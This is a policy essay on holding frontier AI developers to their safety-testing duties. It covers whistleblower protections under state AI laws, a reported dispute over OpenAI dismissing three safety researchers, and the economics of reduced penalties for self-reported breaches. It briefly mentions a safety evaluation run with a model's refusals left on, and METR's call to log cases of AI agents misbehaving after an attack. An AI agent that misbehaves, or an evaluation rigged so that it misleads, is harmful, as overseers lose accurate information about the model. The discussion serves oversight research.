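### Employees who speak up

An employee can know from the start about a shortcut that an auditor might take months to find. Whistleblowers began the Daihatsu case and alerted the FDA to Cetero's false records. The economists Alexander Dyck, Adair Morse and Luigi Zingales studied 216 alleged frauds at large American companies between 1996 and 2004. They credited employees with exposing about 17% of them, compared with 10% for auditors and 7% for the SEC.

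In 82% of the fraud cases with a named employee whistleblower, the employee reported losing their job, resigning under pressure or losing responsibilities. Financial rewards seem to encourage employees to come forward. In health care, where American law often gives whistleblowers a share of what the government recovers, employees exposed 41% of the frauds, compared with 14% in other industries. The state AI laws offer no such reward, and a share of a $1 million penalty would hardly make up for losing a career at a frontier laboratory.

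Those laws do offer some protection. In California, employees who suffer retaliation can sue and recover their legal fees, according to the law firm Wilson Sonsini. Illinois will also require large developers to run an anonymous reporting channel, give whoever files a report monthly updates, and send summaries to directors every quarter. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) notes that New York's law has no whistleblower provisions.

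Illinois, like California, protects only staff who work on critical safety risks. An engineer on a product team who notices that someone left a model's refusals on during a safety evaluation would have to rely on general employment law.

It also matters whom the employee tells. On 9 October 2026, OpenAI announced that it had fired three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni, for a "breach of trust". The company said an investigation had found that they broke its rules on handling sensitive information, and that the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out". The researchers dispute this and accuse OpenAI of putting its own interests before safety. Korbak said he was told the problem was how he had communicated with METR, and replied that talking to METR was his job. The Associated Press reported both accounts in *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers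 in dispute over AI risks* (2026).

Outsiders cannot tell which account is right without knowing what the researchers shared and what they were allowed to share. A developer has good reason to control some information, such as unpatched security flaws, even when sharing with trusted evaluators. But the three wrote that they feared the company's messages about the dismissals had discouraged open disagreement on safety. If so, outside assessments will suffer too, because evaluators depend on staff to tell them where to look.

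California's protection for safety staff covers reports to the attorney general, to federal authorities and to responsible people inside the company. It doesn't mention outside evaluators. Legislators could extend it to reports made to evaluators, at least those the developer has invited in. The developer and evaluator could also agree in writing beforehand what staff may discuss, which would protect the company's secrets and save employees from guessing.

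### What should a confession cost?

The cheapest way for a regulator to learn of a breach is for the developer to report it. Imposing the full penalty on reported breaches encourages developers to stay silent, as it does with flawed test results. But if a reported breach carries no penalty, a developer can cut corners, keep the profit and then report it.

The legal scholars Louis Kaplow and Steven Shavell showed in 1994 that a reduced penalty can avoid both problems. In simplified form, with G as the gain from the breach, p as the chance of discovery and S as the full penalty, the penalty R for a company that confesses should satisfy:

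G < R < pS

Suppose a shortcut is worth $60 million to a developer, the full penalty is $500 million and the chance of discovery is 20%. A developer that takes the shortcut and stays silent will pay $100 million on average. If confessing costs $90 million, it will do better to confess. Because $90 million is still more than the shortcut is worth, a developer that hasn't yet decided will do better to test properly.

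If the chance of discovery falls to 10%, a developer that stays silent pays only $50 million on average, which is less than the shortcut is worth. Any penalty low enough to encourage confession would then be too low to deter the breach. The regulator would have to inspect more often or punish concealment more heavily. A $1 billion penalty for hidden breaches would bring the average cost of silence back to $100 million. Self-reporting therefore can't replace other ways of discovering breaches.

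Experience with pollution supports this. Since 1995 the EPA has waived much of the penalty for companies that find a violation themselves, report it promptly, correct it and prevent a repeat. The EPA can still take back any profit from the violation, and the waiver doesn't cover repeat offences or those that cause serious harm. In 2008 Jodi Short and Michael Toffel found that facilities were more likely to report themselves if regulators had recently taken enforcement action against them. They later found that facilities that reported themselves went on to comply better, though those facilities may have had more conscientious managers to begin with. Alexander Pfaff and Chris Sanchirico found in 2004 that most of the violations companies reported were minor.

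The results for price-fixing are more impressive. In 1993 the US Justice Department began guaranteeing immunity to the first cartel member to confess before an investigation. The economist Nathan Miller found that the number of cartels discovered rose at first and then fell below its earlier level, as one would expect if confessions exposed existing cartels and the fear of them discouraged new ones. But each member of a cartel has to worry that another will confess first. A developer that cuts corners on its own has no accomplices except its employees, so a discount for confessing would probably work less well unless those employees felt safe to speak.

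Current AI law gives developers little reason to confess. California's SB 53 doesn't reduce the penalty for developers that come forward or raise the maximum for those that conceal a problem, and its duty to report incidents doesn't cover a badly run test. A better rule would fix the reduction in advance and offer it only to a developer that reports within a few weeks of finding the problem, hands over the logs and repeats the test. A developer that knew of the problem and hid it should face several times the normal penalty.

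Regulators could prove concealment more easily if developers had to record everything that went wrong. After the Hugging Face attack, METR proposed that companies systematically log cases of agents misbehaving and investigate the worst in depth, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations*. The rules would have to define what belongs in the log. Otherwise a company accused of hiding incidents, as OpenAI is in California's lawsuit, could argue that the missing ones were too minor to log.
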